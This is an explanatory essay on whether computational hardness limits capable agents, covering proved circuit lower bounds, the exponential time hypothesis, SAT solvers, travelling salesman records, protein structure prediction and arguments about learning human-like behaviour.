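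The computer scientist Ben Recht sees the episode as a sign that complexity theory has lost sight of its purpose. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) argues that applied mathematicians often build a model to solve a problem and then become absorbed in puzzles about the model. He thinks complexity theory may be the clearest example. Jack Edmonds looked for a definition of an efficient algorithm in 1965 to explain why his method for pairing up the points of a network was better than trying every possible pairing.

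Sherry and Thompson's data suggest that galactic algorithms are unusual. They collected 113 families of algorithms from textbooks, each a set of methods for the same problem, and could count the steps of the first and latest methods in 65 per cent of them. Including the constants made almost no difference to the measured improvement. They caution that complicated algorithms may have both larger constants and steps that are harder to count, so constants may matter more in the families they couldn't measure. The inversion formulas are therefore a fair guide for most textbook methods, but a poor one for methods designed to achieve a record-low exponent.

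### How often "slightly larger" is true

The third premise is false when running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Even if running time grows with the cube of the size, an agent with a thousand times the budget can solve instances ten times as large. Polynomial running times are also common. In 69 per cent of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families, the running time of the first known algorithm grew more slowly than an exponential. But these families come from textbooks, which don't choose problems by their importance to an agent, so the figure doesn't show how common such running times are among the tasks that matter most to one.

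For exponential running times, the answer depends on whether one measures the gain in absolute or relative terms. Suppose that the weak agent can run 10¹⁵ steps, the strong agent can run a million times as many, and c is 1. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest solvable size rises from about 50 to 70. If it takes 2^(n/100) steps, the largest solvable size rises from about 4,980 to 6,980. An extra 2,000 deliveries or machines in a schedule is more than a slight difference, so in absolute terms the premise fails when the base is small. But both gains are 40 per cent, because the base cancels out of the ratio n′/n, which equals 1 + log R/log(B/c), where B is the weak agent's budget.

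To solve problems twice as large, an agent needs the square of the weaker agent's budget, whatever the base of the exponential. An agent with 10¹⁵ steps would fall behind by a factor of two only if its rival had 10³⁰, and energy and hardware limit how large a budget any real agent can have. The premise is therefore roughly right for two large computers when the cost is steeply exponential.

The claim that a larger budget solves only slightly larger problems is much less convincing when the weak agent has very little computing power. Suppose that checking every assignment of n true/false variables takes 2ⁿ steps. A person who can carry out 10,000 steps by hand can handle 13 variables, while a computer with a trillion times that budget can handle 53, about four times as many. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that even a doubling of the input size is too much to dismiss as slight.

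## When a proved lower bound limits a real machine

All of these calculations assume that the agents use known methods, so a better method could overturn them. A proved lower bound removes that uncertainty because it covers every possible method. But a proof that a problem needs exponential time implies that no machine will ever solve a large instance of it only if several further steps hold, and for most proved lower bounds at least one of them fails.

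### Proving that a problem needs exponential time

The basic tool is the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that programs can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. The proof uses diagonalization to construct a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one instance. Each instance is the text of a program, and n is the length of that text. The correct answer is the opposite of whatever the program answers when run on its own text for up to n² steps. Any program that always finishes within n² steps is therefore wrong about its own text, so no such program solves the problem. A slower program can solve it by simulating each program and reversing the answer. A limit such as n⁴ leaves ample time for the overhead of simulation.

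Problems of this kind are artificial, as Fortnow points out in his survey of Larry Stockmeyer's work. In 1972 Stockmeyer and his adviser, Albert Meyer, found a natural problem that is provably hard. Regular expressions are patterns that match certain strings, such as all strings with two zeros in a row. The problem is to decide whether a pattern matches every possible string, when the notation includes a shorthand for repeating part of a pattern.

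Stockmeyer and Meyer showed how to translate any computation that uses exponential memory into a question about such a pattern. Some of those computations provably need that much memory, so a program that answers all such questions also needs exponential memory, and therefore exponential time. The theorem about n × n checkers uses the same kind of translation.

### From the theorem to the machine

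In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer describe the typical result as a proof that, for some constant c greater than 1, every program for the problem takes at least cⁿ steps on infinitely many inputs, where n is the input's length. Such a bound leaves several ways for a particular machine to solve a particular instance.

A problem can have infinitely many hard instances with wide gaps between their lengths. For example, the theorem could be true even if the only hard instances were those whose length is a power of ten, in which case every instance between 1,001 and 9,999 symbols long would be easy.

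The bound may also matter only for very large instances, because c can be very close to 1. If c is 1.001, a bound of cⁿ does not exceed 10¹⁵ steps until n is about 34,600. The theorem therefore does not rule out that an agent able to run 10¹⁵ steps could solve every smaller instance.

Even a steep lower bound on running time does not limit a machine that has stored the answers. Only finitely many instances exist up to any given size, so in principle a program could contain a table of all the answers and look up the right one in about the time it takes to read the instance. The table might be impossibly large, but its size does not count toward running time.

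Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of finite problems by circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one, and its size is the number of gates. Storing answers takes gates just as calculating them does, so a lookup table can't get around a lower bound on circuit size.

Circuit size also corresponds closely to an agent's resources. A real computer reuses its gates at every clock tick, but one can unroll the whole run into a circuit that uses each gate once. A machine with S gates that runs for T ticks becomes a circuit of about S × T gates, so a lower bound on circuit size is also a lower bound on S × T.

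A lower bound applies to a single device that must answer every instance of a given length. It cannot show that one particular yes-or-no instance is hard, because either a device that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" answers that instance correctly. The hard instances may also be a tiny share of the total.

### A circuit too large for the universe

Stockmeyer and Meyer wanted at least one natural problem for which the lower bound provably takes effect at a modest size. They chose a logic called WS1S, the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor. Its sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. They are built from the successor of a number (the next number), comparisons between numbers, and membership in a set, combined with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, the sentence "every non-empty finite set has a largest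 member" is true, and "some finite set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members" is false. Around 1960, Büchi and Elgot showed that a program can decide whether any given WS1S sentence is true.

The theorem, which first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, is that any circuit that identifies the true sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. The alphabet has 63 symbols, so each takes six bits and the circuit has 3,660 input bits. Stockmeyer and Meyer calculated that the known universe has room for at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons, so the circuit would not fit in it even if each gate were the size of a proton.

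The assumed size of the universe makes little difference. The thesis gave a length of 616 symbols, based on a universe with a radius of 11 billion light years. Fortnow redid the calculation for a radius of 78 billion light years and got 619.

The proof starts from the fact that there are 2^(2^m) functions that assign "yes" or "no" to every string of m bits, but far fewer circuits with 2ᵏ gates if k is slightly smaller than m. Stockmeyer and Meyer took m = 430 and k = 420, so no circuit with 2⁴²⁰ gates can compute some of the functions on 430 bits. Let f be the first such function in a fixed ordering. WS1S can describe circuits concisely enough that, for any 430-bit string x, a sentence of at most 610 symbols states that f gives "yes" for x.

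Suppose a small circuit could decide all sentences of that length. A second circuit, placed in front of it, could turn any string x into the sentence about x. This second circuit needs fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ gates, because only one number in the sentence depends on x. Together the two circuits would compute f with fewer gates than f needs, which is a contradiction. The final bound is 2⁴¹⁷ gates (about 10¹²⁵·⁵) rather than 2⁴²⁰, mainly because the counting step allows only one type of gate.

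Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". The phrase itself names that integer in eighteen syllables. In the theorem, a short sentence describes a function that is too complex for any small circuit, so no small circuit can decide all such sentences. The argument doesn't depend on how the circuit is built, so it applies to every design.

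A second version covers circuits that use random bits and sometimes err. Any such circuit that judges each sentence of 614 symbols correctly with a probability of at least two thirds also needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. If a smaller one existed, a majority vote among about 70,000 copies of it, each with independent random bits, would err so rarely that at least one choice of the random bits would give the right answer for every sentence. Fixing the bits to that choice would produce an ordinary circuit smaller than the theorem for ordinary circuits allows. Stockmeyer and Meyer had no figure for quantum circuits, but expected a similar result to hold for sentences with perhaps thousands of symbols.

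### What a million times the budget adds

The theorem's general form gives a bound for every length of 482 symbols or more. At 482 symbols the bound is about 8.6 billion gates, and each additional symbol usually multiplies it by about ten. This is because the number that encodes x is written in decimal, so one more digit can encode a string about 3.3 bits longer, and each of those bits doubles the number of gates.

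Suppose a weak agent has 10²³ gates, each operating ten billion times a second. If it runs for the present age of the universe, about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it performs 4.3 × 10⁵⁰ gate operations. By the general bound, it cannot decide every sentence of 535 symbols. A strong agent that performs a million times as many operations cannot decide every sentence of 541 symbols. The length at which failure is certain rises by only six symbols, or about one per cent.

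Both agents may fail much sooner, since the theorem gives only a lower bound on the resources needed. Meyer had already shown that the running time of any method for deciding WS1S eventually outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)).

The theorem settles when the bound takes effect and whether a lookup table could evade it, but not how many sentences are hard. Adding a table of correct answers would repair a circuit that is wrong about a few sentences, so a circuit that errs on at most 10¹²¹ sentences of 610 symbols must still have at least 10¹²⁴ gates. But 10¹²¹ is a tiny fraction of all the sentences of that length. Stockmeyer and Meyer described the question of whether any constant fraction had to be hard as wide open. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent deciding most of the sentences it meets, or finding a proof of one that matters to it.

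Stockmeyer and Meyer nevertheless expected most problems with proved exponential lower bounds to have large lower bounds even at small input sizes. These problems include many in logic and game theory, but not the NP-complete problems that arise in planning and design.

### Why the same proof does not work for NP

The WS1S proof depends on short sentences that describe exponentially large circuits. NP-complete problems do not seem able to encode arbitrary exponential computations in this way, and the diagonalization argument needs such an encoding.

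There is also a formal reason why ordinary diagonalization, the method used to prove the time hierarchy theorem, cannot settle whether P equals NP. Such a proof still works if every program is given an extra instruction, called an oracle, that answers some fixed type of question in a single step, because the proof only runs programs and reverses their answers. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that works with every oracle would have to give the same answer in both cases, so no such proof can settle the question.

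Ryan Williams's *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* describes another obstacle, which Razborov and Rudich discovered. Many lower-bound proofs from the 1980s and 1990s contain a fast procedure for telling whether a function is hard or easy to compute. A strong enough proof of that kind would refute even stronger lower bounds that researchers also believe. Progress on P versus NP therefore seems to require methods that examine in detail how programs or circuits work.

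### Circuit bounds for problems in NP

Most functions on n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, by the same counting argument that begins the WS1S proof. Proving that a specific function needs many gates is much harder. A proof that the circuit size of some problem in NP grows faster than every polynomial would imply P ≠ NP.

The main technique for proving lower bounds on unrestricted circuits is gate elimination, which *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) explains. One fixes some of the inputs and simplifies the circuit. For example, an AND gate with one input fixed at 0 always outputs 0, so one can remove it and simplify the gates it feeds. If fixing each input removes at least three gates, a circuit with n inputs must have at least about 3n gates.

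Progress with this technique has been slow since 1974. The record was 3n in 1984 and 3.1n in 2022. Carmosino and colleagues observed in April 2026 that nobody could name a problem in NP that needs even 10n gates, and that one formal version of gate elimination cannot prove more than 5n. The record then rose quickly. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports an improvement to 3.5n by Mishra and Santhanam, and *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a bound of almost 4n. For 3-SAT itself, that paper proves a bound of only about 2.4n.

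These numbers are negligible compared with the WS1S bound. For an input of 3,660 bits, 4n is fewer than 15,000 gates, while the WS1S bound is 10¹²⁵ gates.

A lower bound on gate count proved in November 2026 was the first for a specific function to grow faster than any fixed multiple of the input length. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits the result to Weis and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability. The bound is on the order of N·(log N)^η gates for an N-bit input, where η is a fixed positive number. This is a major theoretical advance but a small practical one. Even if η and the constant factor were both 1, the bound for a billion-bit input would be about 30 billion gates, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

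Lower bounds are stronger for more restricted circuits. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that circuits limited to addition and multiplication cannot efficiently compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without minus signs. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least a constant times". This grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates.

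This lower bound becomes demanding only for very large matrices. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, the bound would not exceed n³ until n was about 530 billion. Computing the permanent may well be hard at much smaller sizes, but this proof does not show it.

### The exponential time hypothesis

Proved lower bounds for NP problems are so weak that researchers have relied on conjectures to estimate how hard these problems are. P ≠ NP is too vague for this because it allows running times of both 2^√n and 2ⁿ, and more computing power helps much more with the first.

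The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε > 0. Encoding 3-SAT as another problem gives a lower bound for that problem too, but the bound weakens as the encoding grows. Suppose one can quickly encode any such formula as a scheduling problem with 5n jobs. Scheduling N jobs would then take at least about 2^(εN/5) steps in the worst case, because a faster method would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. If the encoding needed n² jobs, the lower bound would be only about 2^(ε√N).

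Researchers also made similar conjectures about easier problems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) gives the example of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero. Researchers conjectured that this takes about n² steps, and many other lower bounds depended on that conjecture. Together, such assumptions explained why decades of work had failed to improve on the textbook methods for many problems.

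Within a few weeks in October 2026, AI-found results refuted all of the core conjectures in this network, including ETH. OpenAI checked its refutation of ETH in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time that is still below exponential.

Williams led an outside team that worked to understand and present the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis it refutes, to help. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

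Every lower bound that assumed ETH has now lost its justification, although some of those bounds may still be true. The refutation does not change practical estimates of what real machines can do, because the new algorithms help only at impossibly large input sizes. Those estimates never followed from ETH alone, because the hypothesis did not specify ε or the input size at which the bound would begin. They had to come from the running time of the best known method.

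### How far to trust unproved bounds

Long before these refutations, Williams warned in 2017 that "many present lower bound conjectures may well be false". He thought researchers had strong intuitions about hardness but very little formal understanding of it. His main example was NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Half a century after the time hierarchy theorem, nobody had proved that any problem in NEXP needs circuits larger than polynomial size. Williams suggested that circuits might be more powerful than people assume, since a family of circuits can use a different design for each input length.

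The refutation of ETH supports his warning, but experts have also underestimated hardness. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many were extremely confident that the best exponent for matrix multiplication was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 2.25, so the method from October already has the best possible exponent. Aaronson had doubted that the exponent was 2, but had not expected proving any higher value to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

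The case for P ≠ NP rests largely on the long failure to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem. Computational Complexity gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than checking every group of 300. Because this problem is NP-complete, failures to solve other NP-complete problems quickly also count as evidence. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because researchers had also failed for decades to find the algorithm that refuted ETH.

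Even if P = NP, some problems would remain hard. Lipton (2017), in *P=NP*, points out that the equality would imply that some problems just outside P have no polynomial-size circuits. A proof of P = NP would therefore establish circuit lower bounds far beyond any that researchers could prove directly at the time. Lipton had taken the possibility of P = NP seriously, and he wrote that this implication made him rethink his position.

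The results of 2026 suggest that broad conjectures deserve more trust than precise ones. Most of the conjectures that failed specified a growth rate, such as 2^(εn) for 3-SAT, n² for 3SUM or an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication. VP ≠ VNP, which turned out to be true, means only that no polynomial is enough, and P ≠ NP is similarly broad. These are only a few cases, though, and a broad conjecture is less useful to an agent that needs to know what it can do with given resources.

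Proving a limit on such an agent requires a lower bound for a specific size. Williams gives as an example the claim that no circuit with a million gates can factor 2,048-bit whole numbers. The security of modern commerce depends on claims like this being true, but he wrote that for nearly all the prominent lower-bound problems, researchers do not know how to begin a proof.

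## Typical cases and approximate answers to hard problems

The argument's first premise is that most tasks that matter to an agent are computationally hard. Worst-case results about exact answers do not settle whether this is true, because the premise concerns the instances that agents actually meet and the answers that are good enough for them.

The difficulty of satisfiability depends heavily on the instance. The general problem is NP-complete, but it is easy when every clause has at most two variables. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, so a program can follow chains of these implications. The formula has no solution only if some variable must be false if it is true, and true if it is false. Checking this takes time proportional to the length of the formula, even with ten million variables.

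In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where P ≠ NP and yet every NP problem is easy on average for any distribution that a program can sample from quickly. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself rule out this world, so whether typical instances are hard must be examined separately for each problem and each source of instances.

### Random formulas

Researchers often study average-case hardness with random 3-SAT formulas. To make one, they pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability one half. A clause fails for only one of the eight ways to set its variables, so a given assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ·(7/8)ᵐ. This average falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable.

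Solutions actually disappear earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. The average number of solutions at that ratio is still about 1.13ⁿ because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. When n is large, nearly every formula below the threshold has a solution and nearly every formula above it has none.

In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long a backtracking program took at different ratios of clauses to variables and found that the time peaked sharply near the threshold. With few clauses, the program soon finds one of the many solutions, and with many clauses, a wrong guess quickly leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold, the program has to set many variables before a wrong early guess produces a contradiction.

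The peak is also lopsided. Ten years later, a method called survey propagation found solutions to random formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, just below the threshold. Just above the threshold, programs that must prove that no solution exists are already slow at several hundred variables.

### Clause learning

Formulas that come from chip design, software checking and planning can have millions of variables, and programs solve many of them. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, trace much of this success to the late 1990s, when clause learning replaced plain backtracking. It works like this:

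1. The program guesses that a variable, a, is true and works out what follows. If all but one of the parts of a clause are false, the last part has to be true.
2. When nothing more follows, it guesses again. Suppose it guesses that b is true and then that c is true, and the formula contains the clauses "not a or not c or d" and "not a or not c or not d". Now d has to be both true and false.
3. The program traces the conflict to its causes, which are a and c. It adds a new clause, "not a or not c", to the formula.
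4. It goes back to the point where it had set only a. The new clause immediately makes c false.

A plain backtracking program would run into the same conflict again after changing b. With 30 unrelated variables between a and c, it could repeat the mistake about a billion times.

Later programs also restart often, delete learned clauses that are not helping, and choose their guesses more carefully. While preparing a comparison of old and new solvers, Fichte and colleagues ran the solver Glucose on SATLIB, a public collection of formulas. It solved 43,892 formulas in an average of 0.36 seconds and ran out of time on only 15 of those it could read.

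In a much smaller collection from the early 1990s, Glucose failed on five large formulas about parity learning, which means working out which bits in a string determine whether a sum is odd or even, from examples that include some wrong answers. Changing any one of the relevant bits changes the result, so a partial guess gives the program almost no useful information.

Mathematicians can prove why clause learning fails on random formulas. The program derives each learned clause by resolution, which combines earlier clauses that disagree about a variable. When it shows that a formula has no solution, its steps therefore form a resolution proof of that fact. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold, the shortest such proof for nearly every random formula grows exponentially with the number of variables. This lower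 bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture and holds for typical instances, but it applies only to methods based on resolution.

Nobody has an equally good explanation for why solvers succeed on industrial formulas, and Fichte and colleagues say that theory explains little of what happens in practice. The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. The earlier calculation that a million times the budget adds 20 variables assumes that each variable doubles the work, which is far from true of a typical formula about a chip.

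### Travelling salesman records

Bellman's method for finding the shortest tour of 82,000 stops would need a table with more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries. Researchers have nevertheless found tours for instances of that size and proved them shortest. The first such instance was a chip-design problem with 85,900 points, which the Concorde program solved in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

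Concorde starts with an easier problem. It gives every link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it does not. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each stop once. The numbers on the links leading out of any group of some but not all stops must add up to at least 2. Every real tour satisfies these rules, so the smallest total length they allow is a lower bound on the length of any tour.

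The answer usually contains fractions, such as half of a link. Concorde then adds another rule that every tour obeys but the fractional answer breaks, which raises the lower bound. When new rules stop helping, Concorde picks a link and splits the problem into two, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that avoid it. The search ends when the lower bound reaches the length of the best known tour.

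Finding a good tour usually takes much less work than proving that a tour is the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how researchers found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun, who writes software for finding short tours, found one within an hour that was 0.09 per cent too long, and by the next day he had found one that was later proved optimal. The proof took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time.

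The table gives some exact solutions and, for larger instances, the greatest amount by which the best tour could exceed the shortest one.

| Instance | Stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK pubs | 49,687 | exact (2018), about 250 processor-years |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | exact (2025), about 44 processor-years |
| Chip design | 85,900 | exact (2005–06) |
| Stars | 109,399 | exact, 128 processor-days |
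| Stars | 250,000 | within 0.00043% |
| Towns of the world | 1,904,711 | within 0.047% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | within 0.00074% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | within 0.38% |

The 109,399-star instance is arguably the largest solved exactly, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. The same researchers also solved an instance with 119,614 stars, but it splits into two separate problems. Size is again a poor guide to difficulty, since the pubs took hundreds of times as much processor time as the stars. The Korean computation used a more careful search than the pub computation, though the researchers wonder whether they were also lucky with the Korean instance.

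The world tour indicates how much an agent could still gain from more computing power. The lower bound dates from June 2007, when the best known tour was within 0.07 per cent of it. Helsgaun brought the gap below 0.05 per cent in November 2008. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the latest record, by Yuichi Nagata in October 2025, as 7,515,756 kilometres. Seventeen years of searching shortened the tour by only 192 kilometres, or 0.003 per cent. Even an agent with unlimited computing power could not shorten Nagata's tour by more than 0.047 per cent.

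Delivery companies face extra constraints, such as vehicle capacity, that make exact solutions harder to find. CVRPLib's *Best Known Solution Challenge* reports proven optimal solutions for 61 of the 100 instances in a popular benchmark for this problem. Most of the best known solutions to the other 39 are probably optimal too, but nobody has proved it.

### When approximation is hard too

For some problems, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard in the worst case. MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each clause has exactly three different variables. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple program can guarantee at least that share by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

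In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, for every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to satisfy a share of 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even in formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. The proof builds on the PCP theorem of 1992, which shows how to rewrite a certificate for any NP problem so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. Håstad turned the possible checks into clauses of a formula. If the answer to the original problem is "yes", some assignment satisfies every clause. If it is "no", no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. A fast program that always reached 7/8 + ε on satisfiable formulas could therefore tell the two cases apart and solve every problem in NP.

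This result assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect it. Since the unique games conjecture was proved in October 2026, other thresholds also need only that assumption. One is for the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and researchers had already shown that any better guarantee would be NP-hard if the conjecture were true.

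Similar limits apply to tours, but they depend on which distances are allowed. If distances can be arbitrary, guaranteeing a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. A method that could do so would also determine whether a tour exists using only existing roads, if those roads were given a length of 1 and missing roads an enormous length. If distances are the same in both directions and a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, a fast method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest. Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* describes this result as long known. Under the same conditions, guaranteeing less than about 1.008 times the shortest is NP-hard. For points on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest.

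These thresholds are also worst-case results, and the world tour is far closer to optimal than any worst-case guarantee ensures. Such guarantees do limit how far a weak agent can fall behind. Since a weak agent can always satisfy at least 7/8 of the clauses in MAX-3SAT, no strong agent can satisfy more than 8/7 times as many. This limit doesn't help the weak agent if the clauses describe a chip that works only when all of them hold.

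### Protein structure

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a passage in which Naam lists some important cases of protein folding among exponentially difficult real-world problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In simplified models that place the chain on a grid, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the chain was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The program compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures uses such clues to predict the shape. By 2022 a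 public database held more than 200 million predictions. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

None of this contradicts the NP-hardness results. A protein that folded slowly or unreliably would be of little use to a cell, so evolution favours chains that fold well. AlphaFold also learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so it does not have to calculate the shape from physics alone. Naam was right that exact calculation is hard, but this was a poor predictor of how soon computers would give useful answers.

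AlphaFold 3 left parts of the problem unsolved. Its developers reported that it usually predicts a single static structure, not how a protein moves. For example, some enzymes are open when nothing is bound to them and closed when something is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicted an orderly structure for protein regions that have no fixed shape. A predicted shape also does not show how the chain folds into it.

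### Learning to behave like a person

AlphaFold succeeded by learning from examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning from examples cannot produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented.

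Dr. Ingenia's task is to find a program A, below a given size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the description of a situation, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial in n. The engineer only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

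The proof starts from another problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The problem is to decide, given pairs (x, y), which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does: either a small, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on some of the pairs and test the resulting program on new ones. Success would show that a perfect program exists, and repeated failure would suggest that none does. Since the problem is intractable, no such learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however impressive it looks.

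Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it needs a method that can learn from any source of data that a program can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is a much more specific source. People playing chess, for example, mostly make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial data in Hirahara's problem.

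Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to classifying ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones by average brightness. He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability instance intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the instance might have only two variables per clause.

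van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data. But allowing arbitrary data may have made the imagined task harder than the real one, so the result does not give a lower bound for the real one.

Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that no learning method suits it. One might point out that people can carry out procedures whose results are impossible to learn from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that data showing their intermediate steps might make learning easier. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

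Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is suggestive at most, because evolution had to succeed at only one fixed problem size, with billions of years and a whole planet's resources.

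Even if the proof had been sound, it would have limited how closely an AI can resemble people, not what an AI can do. The AI systems that refuted the exponential time hypothesis did not have to behave like mathematicians to refute it.

### Hard on average, and whether it matters

Some problems are provably about as hard on average as in the worst case. One is computing the permanent of an n × n matrix modulo a prime larger than n + 1. Suppose a program does this correctly for nearly all matrices but may fail on a particular matrix M. A method based on an idea Richard Lipton published in 1991 can still use the program to find the permanent of M. It picks a random matrix Q and runs the program on M + Q, M + 2Q and so on up to M + (n + 1)Q. Each of these matrices, taken alone, is completely random, so the program is probably right about all of them. The permanent of M + tQ is a polynomial in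 t of degree at most n, so these n + 1 values determine it, and setting t to 0 gives the permanent of M. So if the permanent is hard to compute for any matrices, it is hard for a noticeable share of random ones.

Nobody knows of a similar argument for NP-complete problems, but random formulas near the threshold, parity learning with errors, and instances that cryptographers deliberately create all appear to be hard on average. The first premise depends on how often such instances arise in ordinary work. Adams, writing for Pebblebed, assumes that they arise often but does not measure this.

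Fortnow is more optimistic about what computers can achieve. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), he says he thinks AI and other advances have brought us to a world he calls Optiland, which gets most of the benefits of P = NP while its cryptographic codes stay unbroken. He wrote this before Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the codes now in use.

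An agent can also avoid hard instances by changing the task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which do not need to see as well as people if the owner paints lines or barcodes on the floor. Similarly, someone who needs a new protein can choose a chain whose shape is easy to predict, and an engineer can choose a chip design that a satisfiability program can check. Weak agents can do this too, but a strong agent can try more alternatives and rebuild more of its surroundings. Neither kind of agent can do this when an opponent chooses the instance.

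## Better algorithms compared with more hardware

Clause learning and Concorde's extra rules made it practical to solve large instances without new hardware. A strong agent can therefore use its budget to run known methods on larger instances or to look for better methods.

In one well-known case, better algorithms contributed more than faster processors. A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example comes from linear programming, and Sherry and Thompson object that one type of problem may not represent algorithms in general.

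The comparison also depends on instance size, because the speedup from an algorithm with a lower growth rate increases as instances get larger, while the speedup from a faster processor stays the same. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log₂(n) gives the same speedup as hardware about 100 times faster at a thousand items, 50,000 times faster at a million and 33 million times faster at a billion. The speedup exceeds an R of one million at about 25 million items.

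### How often algorithms improved faster than hardware

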